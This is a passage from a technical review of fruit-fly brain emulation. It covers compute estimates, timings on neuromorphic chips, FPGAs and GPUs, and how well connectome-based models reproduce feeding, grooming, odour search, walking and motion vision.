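Sandberg and Bostrom prefer to scale by synapses for compartmental models, because synapses and compartments are the most numerous parts and take up most of the computer's time. Scaling by neurons assumes that each fly neuron has 10,000 synapses, like a human one, so the result for the fly is better treated as an upper estimate.

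At level 4, the figure scaled by synapses is within a factor of four of the 14.5 billion worked out above. This agreement is partly luck, because the 2008 row counts operations for every synapse every millisecond, while the calculation above counts them for every neuron every 0.1 milliseconds and for synapses only when a spike arrives. The factors printed in that row also multiply to 10^19 rather than 10^18. At level 5, the table in effect allows 1,000 operations per compartment per step instead of 120, so its figure for the fly is eight times the 60 trillion above. Sandberg and Bostrom's numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, as they say themselves.

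An appendix to the roadmap miscalculates the memory needed to emulate a human brain with Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. It gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which the 2025 report repeats as the upper end of the range. The stated inputs, 10^15 compartments with 14 bytes each, make 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The larger figure comes from multiplying by the number of neurons twice. Scaling the corrected figure by the number of synapses gives 700 megabytes for the fly.

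### Measured runs

Researchers have timed the fly model on several kinds of hardware. In the table, a figure below 1 means faster than real time.

| Hardware | Nervous system | Seconds of computing per simulated second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional processor, Brian 2 software | FlyWire brain | 4.4 for the sugar experiment; 10–14 with all neurons active | Wang and colleagues |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips, 0.1 ms step | FlyWire brain | 0.054 for the sugar experiment; 0.19–5.8 with all neurons active | Wang and colleagues |
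| 12 Loihi 2 chips, 1 ms step | FlyWire brain | 0.012 for the sugar experiment; 0.10–4.8 with all neurons active | Wang and colleagues |
| One FPGA, 0.1 ms step | Male brain and nerve cord | 0.87 on average | Ye |

Intel's Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip with many small cores, each with its own memory, that send one another spikes as short messages. Wang and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, first used Loihi 2 chips to reproduce Shiu and colleagues' sugar experiment, in which about 20 taste neurons receive input and only about 0.3% of the brain responds. The chips ran it 19 times faster than real time and 82 times faster than Brian 2, the simulator Shiu and colleagues had used.

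They then made every neuron fire randomly at a set rate, and turned the synaptic weights down so far that the spikes had almost no effect on their targets. This tests how fast the hardware can deliver spikes, but not how fast it would run with realistic whole-brain activity. At five spikes per neuron per second, the chips barely kept up with real time. At ten, they took 1.7 seconds to simulate one second, and at forty, they took 5.8 seconds.

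Wang and colleagues had to simplify the network to get it onto the chips. Each core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses, while the best-connected neuron receives input from 10,356 others. Since the weights never change and many are equal, they stored one entry per distinct weight instead of one per sending neuron, which reduced the longest list to 165 entries. They capped 1,091 extreme weights, used whole-number arithmetic, and delivered the taste neurons' input through their synaptic drive instead of forcing them to spike. Average firing rates stayed close to those in Brian 2, with small deviations that the team traced to the capped weights and the changed input. They switched off spike recording while timing the runs because it slows the chips considerably.

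*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated the male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged for a particular task. In 2,000 tests, 3,335 visual neurons received small images of handwritten digits. The chip ran faster than real time in these tests, taking 87 milliseconds on average, and at most 93, to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity. An all-white image, which excites the visual neurons more, took 108 milliseconds, and 5 of 28 artificial patterns also took more than 100.

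The design depends on the model's simplifications, such as giving all synapses the same delay and never changing their weights. Rounding the neurons' states to save memory altered the timing of spikes. Over 20 simulated seconds, only 42% of spikes matched those of the unrounded version, although each neuron's firing rate was off by less than a quarter of a spike per second on average. This is probably tolerable for a model of noisy neurons, but a test on handwritten digits can't show whether the rounding would change the fly's behaviour.

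Ordinary GPUs have run networks much larger than the fly's. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, one GPU ran most test networks about ten times as fast as a 32-core processor, and it ran a network of 10 million spiking neurons, some 70 times as many as in the fly's brain. A model of the cortex under one square millimetre of a mammal's brain surface has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, which is six times the fly's synapse count. The model became a standard test for simulators, and *Constructive community race* (2025) recounts how several technologies ran it in real time and then faster within a few years. As late as 2012, *An open architecture for the massively parallel emulation of the Drosophila brain* proposed spreading the fly's brain over multiple GPUs.

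### Why moving data sets the speed

A processor can add two numbers almost instantly once it has them, but delivering one spike through one connection also means moving about 16 bytes to and from memory. The processor has to fetch the receiving neuron's identity and the connection's weight, find that neuron's drive elsewhere in memory, add the weight, and write the result back. A neuron's partners are scattered, so the next drive to change is seldom near the last one. GPUs are fastest when they read long, regular blocks of numbers and use each number many times, as they do when running a language model. They can rarely do this with a wiring matrix that is almost entirely zeros.

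This limit was tight in Ye's design. Each neuron's state took 41 bits, so all 166,700 neurons needed 0.85 megabytes. Reading and rewriting the states 10,000 times a second would create 17 gigabytes of traffic per second, but the external memory could carry at most 2.56. The states therefore had to stay on the chip. They were slightly too large to fit there, so Ye compressed each one to 24 bits. Ye also cut external traffic by more than half by queueing one record for each spike instead of one for each synapse it would reach.

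The Loihi 2 timings also show that the chips spent nearly all their time delivering spikes. They needed about 0.14 seconds more for each additional spike per neuron per second, and almost no time when the network was quiet. Brian 2, by contrast, slowed by only about 40% between half a spike and forty spikes per second, because it updates every neuron at every step whether or not anything has happened.

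This imbalance has been growing for decades. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites estimates that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has risen 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Slow links affect large models most. Schons describes a 2024 simulation with as many neurons as a human brain that ran at 1/120 of real time on 14,000 GPUs, mainly because the GPUs were waiting for messages from one another. A fly model that fits on one device avoids that delay.

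### Running a model and fitting it

These figures are for running a model whose parameters are already known. Finding the parameters takes many runs, and the 2025 report gives no estimate of the computing required because it varies so much with the model, the data and the method. A rough calculation is still possible.

Shiu and colleagues had only one free parameter to choose, and a few dozen runs would have been enough to choose it. Adjusting all 15 million connection strengths would take far more. The crudest method is to change each strength slightly in turn and check whether the model improves, which takes 15 million runs per round. If each run simulates one second, a round would take about two years on Brian 2, or nine days on Loihi 2 even if loading the changed strengths took no time, and a useful fit might need thousands of rounds.

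Gradient methods, which also train artificial neural networks, need far less computing. They work backwards through one run to calculate how every parameter affected the error, which takes as much computing as a few ordinary runs. But the computer has to store what happened at each step. Two four-byte numbers for each of 140,000 neurons over 10,000 steps take up 11 gigabytes per simulated second, about a hundred times as much memory as the wiring. The program can save memory by storing fewer steps and recalculating the rest, but this takes longer.

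Hardware that runs a finished model quickly isn't necessarily good at fitting one. The compression that let Wang and colleagues use 12 chips works only while the weights stay fixed, so a model that learns couldn't use it. Repeated runs of more detailed models take a lot of computing time on any machine. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* cites a biophysically detailed model of part of the rat's cortex that took about six days on 120 processors to produce ten minutes of activity. A million such runs would take over 16,000 years on the same processors.

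### The body

A closed-loop test also needs a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a human body model with over 300 degrees of freedom that ran on a normal workstation in 2004. Simulating every muscle as soft tissue would take on the order of 100 trillion FLOP/s for a human. A fly has a stiff outer skeleton and far fewer moving parts, so the less demanding method suits it. Sandberg and Bostrom see no major bottleneck here, since an early emulation needs only a body that gives it enough of the right kind of information to act.

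Even an adequate body can take a lot of computing compared with a point-neuron brain. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist's laptop needed at least ten minutes to simulate five seconds of a brain model joined to a virtual body, making it at least 120 times slower than real time. Brian 2 alone was 4 to 14 times slower than real time in tests by Wang and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the machines differ, but simulating the physics and drawing the images probably took a good part of the ten minutes. Another amateur project, *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install*, runs a brain, nerve cord and body in a browser tab, also slower than real time. The body needs no extra computing when the neurons are modelled in more detail, so it matters less at the levels of detail where computing is scarce.

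### Where computing becomes an obstacle

One or a few GPUs can handle a single run of a point-neuron or compartmental fly. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom already thought that modest parallel clusters could run compartmental models of fruit flies and ants. The table shows the level of detail at which a single run needs more than a few GPUs. It scales the 2008 figures by synapses and assumes that a program achieves 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of a GPU's peak. The last column is for fitting the model, and assumes a million runs of ten simulated seconds each, spread over 100,000 GPUs, a cluster that only a few companies could afford.

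| Level | GPU time for one 10-second run | A million runs on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Compartments and ion channels | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 6. Concentrations of small molecules | 14 hours | 6 days |
| 7. Proteins and gene expression | 6 days | 2 months |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 2 months | 1.6 years |
| 9. Locations of protein complexes | 160 years | 1,600 years |

Scaling by the number of neurons would make every entry 28 times larger. Under the less demanding assumptions about molecules given earlier, level 6 would need little more computing than level 5.

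Computing becomes an obstacle to fitting the model somewhere between levels 6 and 8, depending on how often the molecules need updating. It becomes an obstacle to a single run at level 9, where simulating ten seconds of fly brain activity would occupy the whole cluster for 14 hours. Level 10 is infeasible, since the same cluster would need more than a billion years to simulate one second. Most participants in the Oxford workshop expected a human brain to require levels 4 to 6. If a fly brain requires no more than that, a laboratory with a few GPUs can run the model, and only fitting it at level 6 under the more demanding assumptions would require an industrial cluster.

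## How far the wiring and the simplest neuron model go

One GPU can run a point-neuron model of a fly's brain, so the next question is how much of the fly's behaviour such a model reproduces. The cleanest evidence comes from untrained models, in which the strength of every connection is its synapse count times a constant and isn't adjusted to make the model act like a fly. If an untrained model reproduces a behaviour and a rewired control doesn't, the wiring is the likely reason, whereas a trained network can often learn a behaviour whatever its wiring.

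*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* presented an early version in 2019, with 20,089 neurons. Its connections were estimated from images of single neurons, and it simulated the brain only at rest. Shiu and colleagues used real synapse counts and checked their results in living flies.

### Taste and grooming

Shiu and colleagues used a proboscis motor neuron called MN9 to set their one free constant, 0.275 mV of drive per synapse. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so an experimenter can tell whether the neuron is firing by watching the fly.

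The team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at up to 200 spikes a second, which activated 455 neurons. They tested each of the 200 most active neurons in separate runs, switching it on by itself in one and silencing it while the sugar neurons fired in another. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can also make MN9 fire. Silencing any one of 14 of these cut MN9's response to sugar by at least a fifth.

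Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could make MN9 fire. The model was less accurate at identifying which types are necessary. Five of the ten are needed for a real fly to extend its proboscis to sugar, but silencing had a large effect in the model for only three of them.

In a less selective test, the team used light to switch on 106 cell types in the feeding region of living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the rostrum lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of them lifted it.

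An earlier study had suggested that the Ir94e neurons, taste neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies to it. In the model they instead inhibited MN9, though too weakly to stop its response to strong sugar, while bitter-sensing neurons stopped that response completely. Living flies behaved the same way. Activating either group made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water, but only the bitter-sensing neurons stopped them from taking a solution twenty times as concentrated.

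Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had set the model's constant using taste. A fly cleans its antennae when touch-sensitive neurons in them fire. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to an interneuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Based on these counts alone, both groups should drive aBN1. In the model, only the first group did so strongly. The second group also excited three inhibitory neurons that suppressed aBN1. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference between the groups, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested the role of the inhibitory neurons.

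### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91% were correct. Most came from the screen of 106 cell types. Only 14 of those types lift the rostrum, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87% on the screen. The model scored 95%, finding 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. That is much better than guessing, but easy negatives account for much of the overall percentage. Without the screen, 84% of the predictions were correct, or about 49 out of 58.

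The 91% figure covers qualitative outcomes, such as whether a neuron responds or whether silencing it reduces feeding. It doesn't cover spike timing or firing rates, and the team expects the model to get firing rates wrong. The predictions come from only two circuits, both of them short. About 600 neurons, or half a percent of those in the model, responded across all the taste experiments. Some of the predictions, including those about the ten known cell types, concerned results already in the literature. The 91% is therefore good evidence about how well the model predicts feeding and antennal grooming, but it is almost no evidence about how well it would predict other fly behavior.

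Within those two circuits, the exact strength of the synapses matters little. Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% weaker or stronger, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, and accuracy fell only to 85% or 88%. Changing the strength of inhibition relative to excitation by half, in either direction, left accuracy at 88% or 89%. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits matters more. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9, and the false-positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

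Two of the failures have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis in a real fly but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, which inhibits a third neuron that drives MN9. Phantom could therefore release the third neuron from inhibition in a living brain, but every neuron in the model is silent until it receives input, so there is no inhibition to lift. The other failure involves Usnea, a cell type that is necessary for feeding in flies but not in the model. Blocking an enzyme that processes neuropeptides in Usnea had the same effect on flies as silencing Usnea, so these cells probably act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

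The review *Connectomes* (2026) argues that point-neuron models can support predictions only about populations of neurons, because they ignore how a cell combines inputs along its branches and how excitable it is. The feeding results are somewhat better, since many concern single cell types with only a few neurons each. But they may be an unusually favourable case, because the path is short and the constant was chosen to suit it.

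The same kind of model gives less encouraging results for vision. In *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026) fed bar-shaped patterns to simulated neurons just behind the photoreceptors. Many neurons deeper in the optic lobe responded best to bars at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons tended to prefer similar angles. But a neuron's preferred angle was, on average, within 14 degrees of the angle the team predicted from the positions of its inputs, so the simulation added little to the wiring diagram. T4 and T5, the only neurons in which physiologists had directly confirmed a preference for angles, hardly fired. The team suspects that stationary bars were too weak a stimulus for these cells, which detect motion.

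### Fifteen pathways through the brain and cord

FlyWire stops at the neck, so Shiu and colleagues couldn't follow a signal to the legs. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same model neuron, with the same constants, on the BANC map of brain and nerve cord. The network has 172,433 units, which is more than BANC's neuron count, partly because it includes every cell in the connection list. Of these, 6,281 are glia, which are support cells. The non-neuronal cells produce almost none of the spikes.

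They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down the test for each before running it. To pass, a pathway had to change the firing of its target, lose at least half of that effect in a rewired control, and meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. The control was stricter than the one Shiu and colleagues used, which kept only the overall distribution of connection strengths. In the new control, every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, its sign (excitatory or inhibitory), and the synapse counts of its outgoing connections, but its partners were random.

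Seven pathways passed. The LC and LPLC neurons in the table are visual neurons, and many of them respond to approaching objects. The giant fibre is a descending neuron that triggers a fast take-off.

| Pathway | Role in the fly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar taste on the proboscis to MN9 | Extends the proboscis | Passed |
| Bitter taste to MN9 | Blocks extension | Passed |
| LPLC2 to the giant fibre | Escape | Passed |
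| LC4 and LPLC2 together to the giant fibre | Escape | Passed |
| DNa02 to the legs | Steering | Passed |
| PFL3 to the legs | Steering by the central complex | Passed |
| DNg12 to the front legs | Grooming | Passed |
| Giant fibre to its motor neuron | Take-off | Passed only with an added gap junction |
| DNa01 to the legs | Steering | Passed only from the left, with background activity |
| DNp09 to the legs | Walking forward, or freezing | Had an effect only with background activity, opposite to the predicted one |
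| MDN to the legs | Walking backward | Drove the legs, but the model has no way to show direction |
| Sugar taste on the legs to MN9 | Extends the proboscis | Failed |
| LC4 alone to the giant fibre | Escape | Failed at the standard input rate |
| LC16 to the legs | Retreat | Failed |
| LC10a to the legs | Courtship | Failed, because the rewired control responded too |

The two steering pathways, DNa02 and PFL3, passed because stimulating them on one side produced more activity in the leg motor neurons on that side. But when Minnick and colleagues later connected the network to a body, more activity on one side made the model fly turn away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it. Only five pathways therefore passed without doubt about the direction of the behaviour.

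The sugar pathway passed only narrowly. MN9 fired 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, but stayed silent when they fired 100 times a second, the rate at which Shiu and colleagues had tuned their constant to make MN9 respond strongly. That constant evidently doesn't transfer well from one map to another, probably because far fewer of BANC's synapses connect two traced neurons.

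### The 2% rule

Every pathway that drove its target supplies at least about 2% of the synapses onto it. Relay neurons carrying the sugar signal supply 7.6% of MN9's input, and LPLC2 supplies 6.5% of the giant fibre's. LC4, which supplies 2.2%, drove the giant fibre at 80 spikes a second but not at 40. Seven pathways that supply 0.03% or less never drove their targets.

The evidence for a boundary at exactly 2% is weak. The only pathway that falls between those two groups is the giant fibre's output, which supplies 0.5% of its target's input and failed, so the boundary could lie anywhere from 0.5% to 2.2%.

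The equations also imply that the rule can't hold for every neuron in the model. If a target receives steady input through N synapses, and the neurons behind them fire r times a second, its average drive is:

> N × r × 0.275 mV × 0.005 s

The target starts to fire steadily when this reaches about 7 mV, which happens when N × r is about 5,100. If the inputs fire 50 times a second, that takes about 100 synapses, whatever share of the total they make up. For a neuron with 5,000 input synapses, that share is 2%. For a neuron with 500, 2% is 10 synapses, and the input neurons would have to fire 510 times a second, faster than the model's refractory period allows. The rule therefore describes large targets such as MN9 and the giant fibre. It may hold more widely in real flies, because small neurons are more excitable and need fewer synapses to fire.

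### A missing gap junction and missing background activity

The giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons for take-off, counting both sides of the body. In a living fly, gap junctions also connect these cells, but BANC doesn't record them. Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand on each side to represent the gap junctions. When the connection was equivalent to 104 synapses, the motor neuron fired some of the time, and at 208 it fired once for every giant fibre spike. This fits the earlier figure of 162 synapses needed for a single volley to fire a resting neuron. The repair was easy because physiologists already knew where the gap junction was.

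The steering neurons failed for a different reason. DNa02 turns a walking fly partly by reducing existing activity to shorten the steps of the legs on its own side, but the simulated network was silent, so there was no activity to reduce. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random background input of two events a second, DNa01 and DNa02 did lower activity on their own side, as in the fly, although DNa02 just missed the threshold they had set in advance.

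The same background lowered the sugar response below its threshold. At 20 events a second, only the grooming pathway still worked. Taste and steering did not both pass at any background level tested, so uniform noise is probably a poor substitute for a real brain's activity, which differs from region to region.

### Finding odours in a simulated body

Mineault wrote in September 2026 that getting a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem". Minnick and colleagues' second experiment, published the next month, comes closer to such a loop. They placed the network in NeuroMechFly, a physics model of the fly's body, and tested it on searching for odour sources behind walls.

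The loop repeats every 50 milliseconds. The smell at each side of the head sets how fast the receptor neurons on that side fire, and dark shapes in view set the firing of the LC and LPLC neurons. After the network has run for 50 milliseconds, the program counts the spikes of the leg motor neurons, the steering neuron DNa02 and the mushroom body's output neurons. Of these 104 output neurons, 75 promote approach and 25 promote avoidance. The valence is the scaled difference between the two groups' spike counts, and a positive valence means that the fly should approach the smell.

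Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, explored nine arenas with 32 odour sources in total. They reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for the rewired control, 11% with the mushroom body removed and 7% for a random walk at the same speed.

Hand-written rules do most of the navigating. One rule compares the smell on the left and right and shortens the steps on the stronger side, by an amount proportional to the valence. NeuroMechFly's own walking controller produces the stepping, and the leg motor neurons only adjust the size of each leg's steps. The wiring's main contribution to finding an odour is therefore one number, the valence, which averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the rewired control.

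In a further experiment, flies without a mushroom body reached none of the three sources in an arena. Minnick and colleagues then replaced the network's valence with a fixed value of 1.44, and the same flies reached all three sources in every run. The rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. A constant is therefore enough to do the mushroom body's job in an untrained fly. The team had scaled the valence so that the intact network would give about 1.4, and they used the same scale for the rewired network. With its own scale, the rewired network might have found many more sources.

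The experiment shows that a smell signal passes through four layers of real connections and comes out clearly positive, but nearly disappears when the connections go to random partners. It also shows that sensory feedback matters, though this would be true of almost any controller that steers by smell. When the team replayed a fly's recorded leg commands from a slightly rotated start, with the senses disconnected, the fly reached 2% of an arena's sources instead of 94%.

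Minnick and colleagues made the valence changeable by letting a punishment signal weaken the synapses from Kenyon cells onto some of the output neurons. The same synapses weaken when a real fly learns to avoid a smell. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour before training, but after six training episodes the valence was negative and none did. However, punishment without any odour had nearly the same effect, so the flies hadn't learned to link the odour with punishment. The cause was a fault in how the model represents odours.

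### A smell code that never switches off

In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, and different odours activate different sets. In the model, any odour activated about 68% of them. The two odours the team compared most closely shared 90% of their most active Kenyon cells. This activity continued after the brief input that started it had stopped. Because most Kenyon cells fired all the time, punishment weakened their synapses whether or not an odour was present.

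Minnick and colleagues traced the problem to the antennal lobe, where smell signals enter the brain. Some of its local neurons release acetylcholine, so the model treats them as strongly excitatory. They excite the projection neurons that carry the smell signal onward, and the projection neurons excite them in return, which creates a self-sustaining loop. In the fly, much of this excitation passes through gap junctions, and inhibition between smell channels outweighs it.

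Cutting the output of these local neurons to 15% of its original strength fixed most of the problem. Across eight odours, between 5 and 17% of Kenyon cells then responded, and the flies learned to avoid the odour only when the punishment came with it. The fix changes only one number for 105 neurons, but the team chose that number to match recordings of Kenyon cells, so the improved model is no longer based on the wiring alone.

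The model also has the wrong sign for the APL neuron, a large cell on each side of the brain that keeps the smell code sparse by inhibiting the Kenyon cells. APL releases GABA, but the software that predicts transmitters from images labelled it as releasing acetylcholine, so in the model it excites the cells it should inhibit. Correcting this label lowered the share of active Kenyon cells only from 68% to 42%, and correcting every neuron whose transmitter experimenters had verified gave the same 42%. Wrong labels are rare overall, affecting the sign of 2,732 of the 60,448 neurons with one verified transmitter, but a single error can matter when the cell, like APL, connects to thousands of others.

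### A rhythm for walking

Walking tests the untrained approach in another way, because the legs need a rhythm that the brain's command doesn't contain. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) presents the 4,604-neuron walking model that *ApproxBrain* later re-examined. The model covers the front legs and represents each neuron's activity as a firing rate instead of individual spikes. The team drew each neuron's properties at random from plausible ranges, made larger neurons less excitable, and repeated the simulation many times to see which results persisted.

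Researchers applied a steady input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. DNg100, which was already known to make even headless flies walk, was among the best. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time, leaving each one out if the rhythm continued. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained, two excitatory and one inhibitory.

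The three neurons fire in sequence. DNg100 excites the first excitatory neuron, which excites the second. The second excites the inhibitory neuron, which silences both after a short delay. Without excitation, the inhibitory neuron also stops firing, and DNg100 starts the cycle again. In the full network, silencing either excitatory neuron stopped the rhythm, but silencing the inhibitory one did not, because others could take its place.

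Experiments on headless flies confirmed two predictions. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the flies step faster, and stimulating DNb08, a cell type whose function nobody had studied, produced rhythmic leg movements. However, the model didn't coordinate the left and right legs, and some muscles that a walking fly needs stayed inactive. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that a second team, using a different method, found a five-neuron circuit that shares one neuron with the first and includes a possible mechanism for left-right alternation.

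### Rhythm without the right wiring

A leg circuit can produce a rhythm without the fly's exact wiring. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the leg circuits of two male connectomes, MaleCNS and MANC, an earlier map of the nerve cord, with 30 rewired copies of each. The copies ranged from almost random networks to ones that preserved each neuron's number of connections and the number of connections between developmental groups and between legs. In the main test, 9 of the 30 copies of MaleCNS and 14 of the 30 copies of MANC were at least as rhythmic as the original.

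The real wiring did better at coordinating opposing muscles. Each fly leg has around 70 motor neurons, according to *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming*, and they drive muscles that mostly work in opposing pairs. One muscle extends a joint and another bends it, and the leg moves smoothly only if one relaxes as the other contracts. Guan and colleagues scored 20 such pairs by how strongly the activity of the two sides alternated. A network would score 1 if every pair alternated perfectly and below zero if opposing muscles contracted together.

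| Measure | MaleCNS | Its rewired copies | MANC | Its rewired copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination of opposing muscles | 0.31 | at most 0.14 | 0.17 | at most 0.08 |
| Reciprocal-innervation index | 0.48 | all below 0 | 0.38 | all below 0 |

The second row measures a feature of the wiring itself called reciprocal innervation, in which the signals that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent. The physiologist Charles Sherrington described it more than a century ago. In these models, all of a fly neuron's synapses have the same sign, so a single neuron can't do both directly. But it can excite one muscle's motor neurons and also excite an inhibitory neuron that acts on the other's. Guan and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence on both muscles through one or two connections. The index is positive if neurons that excite one muscle's motor neurons tend to inhibit the other's.

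To test whether this arrangement causes the coordination, the team swapped inputs between motor neurons of opposing muscles. They chose swaps that barely changed how much excitation and inhibition most motor neurons received. In MaleCNS, the coordination score fell from 0.31 to −0.08, meaning that opposing muscles tended to contract together, but the rhythm continued. Swapping inputs among motor neurons of the same muscle group preserved about 89% of the score. The same drop occurred in MANC, but the results there did not meet two of the conditions the team had set in advance.

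This is probably the best evidence so far that an untrained model depends on the exact wiring and not only on its general statistics. It also weakens the case for treating a leg rhythm as a success. Pugliese and colleagues' circuit is still more than a generic oscillator, because their model predicted what an unstudied cell type would do. Guan and colleagues' controls don't test that prediction.

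The coordinated networks are still a long way from walking, though. Only 9 of the 20 muscle pairs in MaleCNS contributed to the score, six of them at the joint between body and leg. The rhythm ran at about 2 to 4 cycles a second in MaleCNS and 1 in MANC, while a walking fly takes 7 to 15 steps a second. For each network, real or rewired, Guan and colleagues also tried 132 combinations of three overall settings and kept the one that gave the best coordination. This was fair to the controls, but each score reflects the best settings found for that network.

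The result depends on glutamate being inhibitory. In earlier, shorter simulations, treating it as excitatory removed the real network's advantage over the most faithful rewired copies. The model also did poorly when Guan and colleagues used it to predict whether activating each of 12 groups of neurons would extend or bend the leg. It got 7 right, while rewired copies got between 4 and 10, and a simple rule based only on each group's transmitter got 9. Nobody has yet compared the predicted timing of opposing muscles with recordings from walking flies.

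## Filling in unknown parameters by fitting

The untrained models mostly ignored differences in how individual neurons and synapses behave, because a connectome doesn't record them. Another approach is to keep the wiring fixed and have a computer search for the missing values, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strongly each kind of synapse acts. The computer looks for values that make the model either match recordings from living flies or perform a task that the real circuit probably performs.

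In the best-developed example, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues trained a model of motion vision on a task, without recordings of neural activity, and then compared its neurons with real ones (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024).

### Training a model of motion vision

The optic lobe repeats nearly the same small circuit, called a column, behind every facet of the eye. Lappalainen and colleagues pieced together an average column from partial reconstructions containing 1,801 neurons and repeated it 721 times. The resulting model has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

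Each neuron is a point neuron that never spikes, like many real neurons in this part of the brain. Its voltage v changes as follows:

> τ × dv/dt = (rest − v) + the sum, over all sending neurons, of (s × n × r)

The connectome gives n, the number of synapses from each sender. The sender's output, r, is its voltage when positive and zero otherwise. Photoreceptors also receive light as input. That leaves three kinds of unknown: the time constant τ, the resting voltage, and the strength s of a single synapse. The team took the sign of s from measurements of which transmitters and receptors each cell type makes, and found the rest by training the model.

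The model uses one time constant and one resting voltage for all neurons of a type, and one value of s for all connections from one type to another, which keeps the number of unknowns small. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a Tm3 cell onto the same T4 cell can be stronger or weaker than five from the Mi1 cell. The model has 734 parameters in all, made up of 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths (Dhawan, 2026, *FlyHack*). There are 65 time constants and resting voltages for 64 cell types because CT1, whose branches work separately, counts as two. Each synapse strength covers about 2,500 connections on average. Without a connectome, the team would have had to estimate over a million parameters.

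The training task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in an image. The team played clips from Sintel, an animated film for which the true motion is known, onto the model's photoreceptors. A small additional network, the decoder, estimated the flow from the activity of the model's neurons. The decoder receives activity from only one instant at a time, so it can't detect motion by itself, and the fly network has to compare earlier and later images. After each round, a gradient method adjusted the 734 parameters and the decoder to reduce the error. The team trained 50 models with the same wiring this way, and they ended up with different parameters.

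### How well the trained models match real neurons

Most neurons early in the visual system respond either to brightening (ON cells) or to darkening (OFF cells). Experiments have shown which kind 32 of the modelled cell types are. The median response across the trained models matched all 32, and the model with the lowest task error matched 30. In the models, T4 cells correctly responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, while their input cells showed no preference for a direction of motion. The team compared the models with 26 earlier studies and found broad agreement. One exception was Tm4, an input to T5, whose modelled response to a flash of light was the opposite of the real cell's.

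The models detect direction much as the fly does. A T4c cell, which responds most strongly to upward motion, receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from above. A bright edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, which then cancels the excitation.

Lappalainen and colleagues also trained models with less information, to find out which ingredients the predictions depend on.

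| What the model was given | ON or OFF preference | Whether T4 and T5 detect direction | Which direction each prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections between single neurons and their signs, but no synapse counts; training | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| Connections between cell types only; training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

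The 32 correct preferences are weak evidence for fitting, because random parameters do about as well once the signs of the connections are right. Fitting contributes direction selectivity, which depends on timing.

The team also tested how finely a model has to distinguish cell types. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type did not worsen the predictions, and neither did merging the T5 subtypes. Merging all 37 excitatory types into one and all 22 inhibitory types into another made the predictions about as poor as random parameters did. Shiu and colleagues' whole-brain model makes even fewer distinctions, so it probably can't reproduce motion vision, however accurate its wiring is.

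### Fifty models with one wiring diagram

The 50 models fall into distinct groups. For T4c, one group correctly prefers upward motion, another prefers downward motion and a third has no preference. Their average task errors are 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group has the lowest error, but it is less than half a percent below that of the downward group. The two directional groups differ in their Mi4 and Mi9 cells, which inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 is an OFF cell. Models that swap these preferences also reverse the direction T4c detects.

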